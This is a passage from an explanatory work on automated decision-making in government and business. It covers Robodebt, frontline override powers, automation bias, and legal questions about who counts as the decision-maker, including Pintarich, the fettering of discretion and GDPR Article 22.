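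The department also missed a chance to learn from the lawyer's first message, which was evidence that a shortened record could cancel a lawful visa. This might have happened to other people too. Anderson, the Ombudsman, recommended that the department review how it records tribunal decisions and why the correction took so long. The department agreed to all six of his recommendations, which included two apologies.

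### Robodebt while it was running

Robodebt, the scheme that miscalculated Australian welfare debts from July 2015 to November 2019, put hundreds of thousands of people in a similar position. Its software, which used no learned model, compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt.

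Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and truthfully declared no income while she was on benefits for the other half. Her employer reported $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this made it look as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove that she owed anything.

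The department had compared these records for years, but only as a starting point for a compliance officer, who read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the official overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

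Managers told compliance officers to direct people to the website. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Many people had moved house since claiming and never saw a letter. Others had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. An advocacy service told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had been unable to override the automated process for a client with a brain injury.

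Johnson (2023) reported on submissions in which frontline workers said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The workers wrote anonymously because they feared repercussions. The Canberra Times reported that a Ms Taylor was one of several public servants who testified that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

This complicates Davies's picture of a broken link, because some of the information did reach people with influence. Karen Harfield, a general manager at the department, said that by about September 2016 she knew officials were averaging more people's incomes than they had intended. According to The New Daily (2022), she testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more debt reviews. Managers who have promised savings have a reason to ignore complaints that would reduce them, even when those complaints reach them.

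### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gave the public a detailed account. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. He signed their document, agreeing that they should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging and falsely said the method of assessing income would stay the same.

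Holmes found that the scheme continued through "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. This is not a responsibility gap, because the calculation was simple enough to do on paper, officials knew beforehand what was wrong with it, and documents recorded who had seen the warnings.

Finding out who had done what proved easier than imposing consequences. A public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*. Only the four still working in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the inquiry could examine former agency heads.

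The inquiry named two of the twelve officials, and the other ten remained anonymous. The public broadcaster SBS reported that Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches. Her successor, Renée Leon, had committed 13, including misrepresenting her department's legal position, according to The New Daily (2024). Leon defended her role and called Robodebt a failed policy.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate because it expected to find little new evidence, The Canberra Times reported in *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026. The commission found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled another department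 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either case to prosecutors because the officials' key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. Holmes had referred Morrison for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), but the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objected that the six had given their evidence in private. Public hearings might have endangered a later trial, as the commission argued, but no trial took place.

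Four people received sanctions over Australia's Robodebt scheme, and several others lost their reputations. These consequences were small for a scheme that wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 people and led several to take their own lives. *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens* (Head, 2026), an article for the World Socialist Web Site, slightly overstates this in concluding that everyone responsible had escaped "scot-free".

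The government itself paid much more, agreeing in a 2021 settlement to pay $112 million on top of refunding or cancelling debts. The victims' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is an average of $3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

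Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in all, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The welfare package that introduced it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Taxpayers bore the cost, so the compensation helped the victims without making any official or minister answer for the scheme.

Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, moved a parliamentary motion that apologised to frontline workers as well as to the victims.

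### When fixed rules are a good defence

A deployer may have a good reason to give its staff no power over a decision. For example, a hospital coordinator might phone patients when a donor kidney becomes available, in an order set by a computer. If she could move a name up the list, a rich patient could bribe her, a politician could press her to help a relative, and a desperate family could threaten her. Because she can't, they have little reason to try. Two patients with the same medical facts also get the same place, whichever coordinator is on duty.

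Fixed rules don't abolish favouritism. Someone can still bribe the technician who enters the test results or lobby the people who write the ranking formula. But a few rule writers are easier to watch than hundreds of coordinators.

The arrangement is defensible if other people have the power the coordinator lacks. A doctor should be able to correct a wrong blood group, and a named committee should have to defend the ranking in public and change it if it works badly. When a patient complains, the coordinator can then truthfully say "I can't change this" and give them the number of someone who can. The hospital, like the honest department chair, can explain why it gave the decision to somebody else.

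Mr D's department had no such excuse, because its officials did not need protection from bribery to compare a database entry with a tribunal's decision, and correcting a false record gives no one special treatment. Any system of fixed rules needs someone who can make such corrections quickly, because rules treat like cases alike only if the facts are right.

Robodebt also fails because its software used only one figure, a person's total income for the year. It therefore gave the same average income to a woman who had earned $26,000 evenly over the year and a woman who had earned it all in six months.

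An organisation can also learn from the staff who relay its decisions, without letting them change individual results. Holmes recommended that the welfare agency consult frontline workers when it designs programmes, set up a process for managers to respond to their feedback, and send senior executives to work in frontline service for a time. None of these measures would give clerks influence over results that they could sell. The government accepted the proposals at least in principle, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in 2026 that the government had still not committed to safeguards for automated decisions across its departments.

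## The power to override and whether staff use it

The most direct way to correct a wrong result is to let the worker who sees the mistake change it. Listening to frontline staff may improve next year's rules, but it doesn't help the person affected today. Many laws and policies require something similar, a "human in the loop" who must approve or may change each result before it takes effect. Australia forbade its home care assessors to change results, while staff elsewhere have kept the power but seldom use it. More overriding would not always be better, because people also overrule correct results.

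### What an effective override takes

An override is effective when the worker can recognise a wrong result and replace it with a better one.

| The worker needs | Meaning | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Her employer and the software let her change the result | She can only report the mistake |
| Information | She can see the facts behind the result and any others that matter | She has nothing to set against the result |
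| Competence | She can tell a wrong result from a merely surprising one | She may replace a right result with a wrong one |
| Time | She can look into the case before the decision is due | She accepts what the screen shows |
| Freedom from penalty | Disagreeing with the system does not count against her | She overrides only when she is certain, or never |

Corcoran's leasing manager lacked the information to question Monica Douglas's score. An employer can protect staff from being penalised for overriding the system and still reasonably ask for their reasons, or dismiss a clerk who sells favourable decisions.

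*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and either can fail at several points. The relevant fact has to be available, and the worker has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the permission, skill, willingness and time to act. If a death record is three screens away from the benefit calculation, a clerk could find it, but she probably won't with a queue in front of her.

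The same team judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a written right to override doesn't by itself show that oversight works. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that there was a risk neither would feel responsible. They also warn that bad oversight arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which puts workers in a moral crumple zone.

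Some philosophers ask for more than an override. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and defined it with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that each outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

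The SafeRent Score did badly on the tracking condition because it left out the voucher that would pay most of the rent, and a landlord has good reason to care whether the rent will arrive. Giving a leasing agent an override would not have met the tracing condition either, because she didn't know how the score worked. A system that ranks patients for donor kidneys could meet both conditions without a frontline override, as long as it uses the right medical facts and a committee understands the ranking and answers for it.

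The tracking condition does not specify which reasons are relevant. If a ministry wants to save money and a jobseeker needs training, a system can follow the ministry's reasons perfectly and still fail the jobseeker.

### Overrides that existed on paper

From 2014, Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A fixed scoring formula, not a learned model, assigned the profiles using 24 pieces of information. Eight came from the person's registration, and the clerk collected the other 16 in an interview by choosing answers from a list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Job centres spent most of their money on the second profile and offered little to the third, which included many people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions.

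The formula was supposed to advise clerks, who could refuse its result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Later research still put corrections below 4%. Most clerks lacked the time to consider individual cases, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone questioned a decision afterwards. Agreeing with the computer was also less work, because they had to give a reason only when they disagreed.

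In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low override rate is weak evidence that the formula was usually right. Some clerks also effectively overrode the formula by choosing interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, which left no record of their disagreement. After the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data the system used, the government moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

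Staff at the American company naviHealth seem to have faced more direct pressure, although part of the story is still only alleged. The company manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private form of America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth, an insurance group, bought it in 2020. A naviHealth model called nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need.

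The tool estimated that one patient, named Walter, would stay in rehabilitation for 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer's plan stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure and asserted that she had recovered too well to qualify for more care, according to records obtained by Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT. STAT also reported that, in internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

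On a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an employee's average, she could let one patient stay longer only if others went home sooner than predicted. Either way, a medical employee would have missed her target if she often disagreed with the forecast, though she was formally free to do so.

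The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* goes further than the documents about the goal, alleging that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*.

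On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, which according to STAT (2026) include records of how naviHealth trained employees to use nH Predict and assessed them on it. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) points out that the order did not decide the merits. The training and assessment records should still be good evidence on the allegation, because they would show what happened to an employee who missed the target.

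India's ration shops sell subsidised grain to poor households, and many of them check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists the exclusion of people by these checks among real-world data failures, alongside the Boeing 737 MAX. A check can fail because manual work or age has worn down the customer's fingerprints, or because the connection drops. This can happen even when the shopkeeper has known the customer for years.

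In 2017 the central government told states to serve people in this position anyway and record the sale as an exception. That let shopkeepers override the system, but doing so was risky. The fingerprint check was meant partly to stop them from selling subsidised grain on the side, and a sale without a fingerprint can look just like theft in the records. An honest shopkeeper may therefore find it safer to send a customer home without grain.

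### Whether people override well

Staff may overrule the wrong results even when they have enough time and do not fear their supervisors. This is the main concern of *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviews 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, a term none of the seven defines precisely. The policies appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects either.

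Most of the evidence Green found suggests that people defer to automated systems and check less carefully for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. They overlook problems the system did not flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result can make the bias worse, because they increase people's trust in wrong results.

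American judges too often override statistical tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, mostly to jail people whom the tool recommended releasing. In some studies, they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green thinks a deeper difficulty is that a government usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the algorithm's predictions. Checking a prediction made by a method you can't see is harder than making your own. This objection is strong when the worker has only the information that the system had, but much weaker when she knows something that wasn't in the system's data, such as that the applicant's wife died in March.

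Green's 2021 review relies on older research, much of it on pilots, judges and volunteers in experiments. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues draws on newer studies and still lists the same failures: overseers miss errors and introduce biases of their own, and explanations don't reliably help them. It adds that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting results quickly.

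Automation bias may be less of a problem in public services than in cockpits. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert. This does not show that people ignore bad advice.

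Their second experiment found selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever made the prediction. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. If selective adherence does occur at work, a clerk with the power to override could reverse bad results for some applicants and let them stand for others.

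The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model, trained on earlier reports, that rates each case from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough. For a time some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

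The screeners used their own judgment as well as the scores. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their judgment seems to have been right, since after an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, against 15% of the rest. When a score was too high, however, screeners corrected for it noticeably only in the highest range.

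De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did so well, but they suggest some reasons. Screeners heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's database. They had also done the job for years without a score. This last advantage may disappear, because people who join after a tool arrives never learn to work without it. The results are from 2016 and 2017, so a county relying on them today would need to know how many of its screeners had experience working without a score.

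### When staff ration their overrides

A worker who is allowed to override any single result may still be unable to override many. Managers notice a clerk who disagrees every day, and a housing programme has a limited number of places. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) therefore treat overrides as a budget and ask when a caseworker should use one and when she should save it.

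Suppose a staff member has one override to use over two weeks. Each week a rule gives a place in transitional housing to the needier of two households, and half the time the other household would benefit more. In those cases, overriding the rule gains an average of ten extra months in a stable home. Saving the override for the second week therefore gains five months on average, because she has a one in two chance of needing it. She should use it in the first week only if it would gain more than five months.

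With more weeks and more overrides, she compares the gain from overriding now with what the override would be worth later. If τ weeks and *k* overrides are left, the threshold for overriding is V(τ−1, *k*) − V(τ−1, *k*−1), where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining weeks. The threshold falls when she has more overrides left.

Doubling the gain from every override would not make a staff member override more often, because the value of waiting would double too. How often she overrides depends on how the gains are distributed. If a few cases are far more serious than the rest, as when a family is in immediate danger, she should save her overrides for those. If the gains are all fairly similar, she has little reason to wait and should use her overrides early.

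Pokharel and colleagues studied records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when no algorithm was in use there. They reconstructed the caseworkers' usual practice with a short decision tree and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Caseworkers responded to the number of free places. For each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would hold back a place the tree predicted they would give fell by about 5%. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

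The Monday pattern fits a caseworker who uses her overrides early in the week, but it could also arise because difficult cases build up over the weekend. The link with free places is more convincing, though a caseworker who wasn't rationing her overrides would also give out more places when more were free. The study is most useful as a warning that a deployer that sees few overrides may conclude that its staff agree with the system, when they are saving their objections for the worst cases. Polish clerks who worried about their supervisors may have done the same.

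### The case for forbidding overrides

People who would forbid overrides can accept that systems make mistakes, but they argue that staff will make more of them, and less fair ones. Overrides would bring back some of the regional differences in funding that Australia's ban was meant to remove. The example of the American judges shows that overrides can also bring back racial bias, even when the tool gives two defendants the same score.

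Overrides also tend to favour whoever is best at asking for them. Monica Douglas won her second appeal after a housing group helped her write it, and an applicant with an equally good case and no help might have given up. A worker who has just met a frail old man will also want to give him more care. If most overrides raise the cost of a case, spending gradually rises until the government cuts everyone's budget or lengthens the queue.

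Poland's formula shows how an override can conflict with a budget. The ministry set the cut-off scores so that about 60% of unemployed people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, and it later changed the split to 70% and 15%. The profiles were partly a way of dividing up money. A clerk who moved every deserving person into the second profile would have undone that division, even if each move was justified. The ministry should have been open about this purpose, but someone does have to decide how to divide a limited budget.

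An override can expose the worker who holds it to blame for the system's errors, whereas a worker without one can truthfully say that the decision was not hers. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that human oversight policies make it easy to shift blame this way, because agencies can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame its operator when they don't.

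These arguments against overrides are strongest where the worker has little information that the system lacks, and where many people compete for a fixed amount of money. They are weaker where the record is clearly wrong, because correcting it adds no spending beyond what people were already entitled to under the rules.

A ban on overrides also leaves discretion with anyone who types in the answers. The Polish clerks who chose answers to get the profile they wanted could have recorded a disagreement instead, and a ban would have removed that honest option. Green doesn't recommend a ban, but thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

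### When overriding reduces errors

Overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if staff correct more errors than they introduce. That requires *e* × *d* to be greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of the system's results that are wrong, *d* is the share of those wrong results that staff correct, and *f* is the share of right results that staff make wrong.

Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and staff wrongly override 5% of the 900 correct decisions, adding 45 errors. Overrides then reduce the total number of errors only if staff correct more than 45 of the original 100. If they correct 60, the total falls to 85, made up of 40 original errors and 45 new ones. If they correct only 30, the total rises to 115.

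The better the system is, the harder it is for staff to improve on it. The table keeps *f* at 5%.

| System errors in 1,000 cases | Right results that staff spoil | Share of errors staff must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | Impossible, even if they correct them all |
| 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 300 | 35 | About 12% |

Overriding reduces errors if, and only if, more than half of the overrides are corrections. A deployer can check this without knowing how often its system is wrong, which it rarely knows. An independent reviewer can take a random sample of overrides and count how many were corrections. If most were mistaken, staff need better information or training, or less freedom to override. The sample won't show how many errors staff missed, so the reviewer should also check some decisions that staff left unchanged.

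The override rate also limits how many errors staff can correct. At the early Polish rate of just under 1%, clerks changed fewer than 10 results in 1,000. If the formula was wrong in 100 of those 1,000 cases, more than 90 people were left with the wrong profile, even if every override corrected an error.

The Allegheny figures show how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. Screeners declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the software flagged as high risk, and 43% of those it flagged only because of the fault. Most of the overrides of flagged cases could have been corrections only if about 40% or more of the flags were wrong. That is unlikely, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say that most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

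This doesn't mean the screeners did more harm than good. The score measures long-term risk, and the county did not expect staff to follow it every time. A screener might reasonably close a case with a correct score of 19 because a colleague had just investigated the same family. To weigh the harm against the good, the county would need to know which families needed a visit, and it can't learn that about the families it never visited.

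The sum also treats all errors as equal. Ending a patient's rehabilitation too early may leave her unable to walk, while extending it unnecessarily wastes a few days' payment. If one early discharge is as bad as ten unnecessary extensions, overrides that prevent 10 early discharges and cause 45 unnecessary extensions do more good than harm, although they increase the number of errors. A system that wrongly refuses everyone with a rare disease may also be worse than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random, because the same people are refused each time they apply.

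The sum also leaves out what the deployer can learn from the reasons staff give for overriding. Those reasons can reveal a fault in the formula, and correcting it also helps people whose caseworkers never noticed it. But Poland's clerks had good cause not to give any reasons.

There may also be a duty to hear a person before doing something serious to them, whether or not hearing them makes the result more accurate. A careful manager might have read Mary Louis's references and still refused her the apartment, but somebody would have considered her reasons. A worker who isn't allowed to change the result can listen to such reasons but can't act on them.

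## What the law counts as the decision and who must answer for it

An affected person who wants someone to act on her reasons can ask a court to set the decision aside. Before ruling on whether it was lawful, the judge has to establish that there was a decision, what it was and who made it. This is easy when an official reads a file and signs a refusal. When software produces the refusal and a clerk posts it, the decision could be the formula, the score, the letter or the clerk's choice not to object, and each may come from a different person.

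Time limits for appeals usually run from the date of the decision, and an agency that has decided a matter often can't reopen it. The agency may therefore have as much reason as the affected person to argue about whether a decision was made.

### The tax letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, filed four years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which roughly $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, spoke to both men in early December. Celantano understood that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered whether to waive the interest.

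Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software produced and sent a letter he had not read. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on the last day. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

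Pintarich argued that the office had already used the letter to waive the interest and so could not decide the matter again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the letter as he did, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that Celantano had never reached. He wrongly thought that he lacked the authority to waive so large a sum.

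AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority in *Pintarich* found the reasoning in an earlier immigration case, *Semunigus*, persuasive. The tribunal member in *Semunigus* had plainly made up his mind, and the court only had to decide when his conclusion became final. Justice Kerr, dissenting, objected that *Semunigus* was a poor guide to whether someone had decided at all.

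Kerr preferred to ask whether an officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, he was handling the request, and he meant to send the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs a mistyped version without checking it, and who could not then disown the letter by explaining what he had been thinking.

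Kerr's rule is better for someone who receives an official letter, because she can see the letter but not the officer's thoughts. It would sometimes bind an agency to a computer's mistake, at taxpayers' expense. But an agency can argue that a mistaken decision is legally invalid, which the tax office chose not to do. Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that their ruling might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but they thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be, since agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

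Celantano spoke to the taxpayer, but when software handles a case from start to finish, no human reaches any conclusion about it. On a strict reading of the majority's test, nobody has decided such a case. The majority allowed that the test might not suit every dispute, so a court might still be able to review a fully automated refusal.

Pintarich might have done better by arguing contract or estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. His lawyers raised these arguments only on appeal, and the court held that this was too late. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger won a small claim in British Columbia after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. He did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada had reached a conclusion. The tribunal held that the airline had carelessly misled him, and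 it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

### Statutes that name a decider

Legislators can remove the doubt by naming a decision-maker. Under Australia's social security law, the head of the responsible department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the head's own. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

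The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority from Parliament before it can make decisions under legislation. The bill must also name, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency.

This stops an agency from arguing, as the tax office did, that nobody decided, and it makes clear that the decision does not belong to the clerk who delivers it. But a department head who is legally the author of thousands of decisions won't have read most of them. She can answer for the system as a whole, but if the statute requires someone to consider each person's circumstances, naming her as the decider does not mean that anyone has done so.

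### The rule against fettering discretion

When Parliament says that an official *may* do something, rather than *must*, it gives the official discretion. Public law forbids her to commit in advance to how she will use that discretion, which lawyers call fettering, or to hand the choice to someone who has no authority to make it. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists both rules among the things judges check when they review a public body's decision. He explains that judges normally ask only whether the official made the decision lawfully, not whether it was the best one.

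An official may still have a policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the minister refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, as long as the minister was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

The English Court of Appeal recently applied the rule to the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled migrants, many of them from the Caribbean, prove their right to live in the UK. *Discretion restated* (2026), a summary by the law firm Capsticks, reports that the Home Office refused Ms Hippolyte because she had not lived in the country continuously for the required period. The Home Office told her that discretion was not appropriate because she had failed a mandatory requirement. The court held that officials must at least be willing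 to consider whatever an applicant wants to tell them.

A lower court had agreed that the Home Office broke the rule, but it let the refusal stand because she would very probably have been refused anyway. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the judge had in effect predicted how officials would use a discretion they had never used, though it accepted that the Home Office might well refuse her again. The ruling gives some legal support to the idea that a person is owed a hearing even if it would not change the outcome.

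Some fixed rules are still lawful. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Fettering Discretion* (2026), the High Court upheld the Home Secretary's rule that she would issue proof of immigration status only as an electronic visa. That rule concerned the form of the proof, not who could stay in the country.

Software that applies set criteria to everyone is an obvious way to fetter discretion. Iain Anderson therefore argued in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* that agencies should not let automated systems make discretionary decisions. An expert council gave the Australian government similar advice in 2004, recommending such systems as aids to a human decision-maker. Leaving these decisions to people loses some of the consistency that Sales counts among the main benefits of automation.

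The rule also protects only discretion that the law has granted, so it does not help Australia's home care assessors change a funding level. It generally does not bind private companies either, so it did not stop Metropolitan Management Group from telling Mary Louis that it never accepted appeals.

### Payments cancelled without the required choice

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of penalties for people on unemployment payments who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. Those who miss several collect demerits and can enter a "Penalty Zone". If they fail a third time there without a reasonable excuse, they lose their payment for four weeks and must then apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia runs the payments.

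Until April 2022, an official at Services Australia who found no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response. The change was partly meant to help people who, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software to let officials use the new discretion. It applied fixed rules and cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The officials had decided only that the person had no reasonable excuse. They had not considered whether to cancel the payment, and the system had no step for doing so.

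The mistake affected 964 people, who lost their payments in 985 decisions up to July 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service. The Ombudsman gave a legal opinion, not a court ruling, but both agencies accepted the recommendations in his first report.

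The majority's test in *Pintarich* would have made it hard to find a decision here, because no one reached a conclusion about whether to cancel. But the social security law treats a computer's decision as the department head's, so the cancellation counted as a decision by the department head. It was unlawful because nobody had used the discretion.

Responsibility for the mistake is more spread out. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes to the process because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Staff also wrongly assumed that the people drafting the law knew how the software worked, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

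By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of the basic payment at 2025 rates. The Ombudsman called the department's approach unfair, partly because people had to find old records to claim for other losses. Someone who fell behind on rent in 2022 may no longer have the letters to prove it.

Simon Duggan, the department's head, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it expects to resume these cancellations in the first quarter of 2027, with a human involved where the law requires discretion. DEWR restarted two other penalties on 26 October 2026, although the digital safeguards that Parliament ordered in 2022 were still in draft. Welfare groups objected in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink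 payment cancellations* (2026). One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimated from its own analysis that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled, far more than the Ombudsman examined.

Adding a "Cancel this payment?" screen would fix the software, but an official who clicked "yes" every time without thinking about the person would still be breaking the law.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

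Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a stopped benefit or a refused loan. It applies whether the system uses fixed rules or a learned model.

A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore allows a government to automate benefit decisions if parliament has passed such a law.

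The word "solely" matters because a deployer could try to avoid the article by having an employee pass on the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

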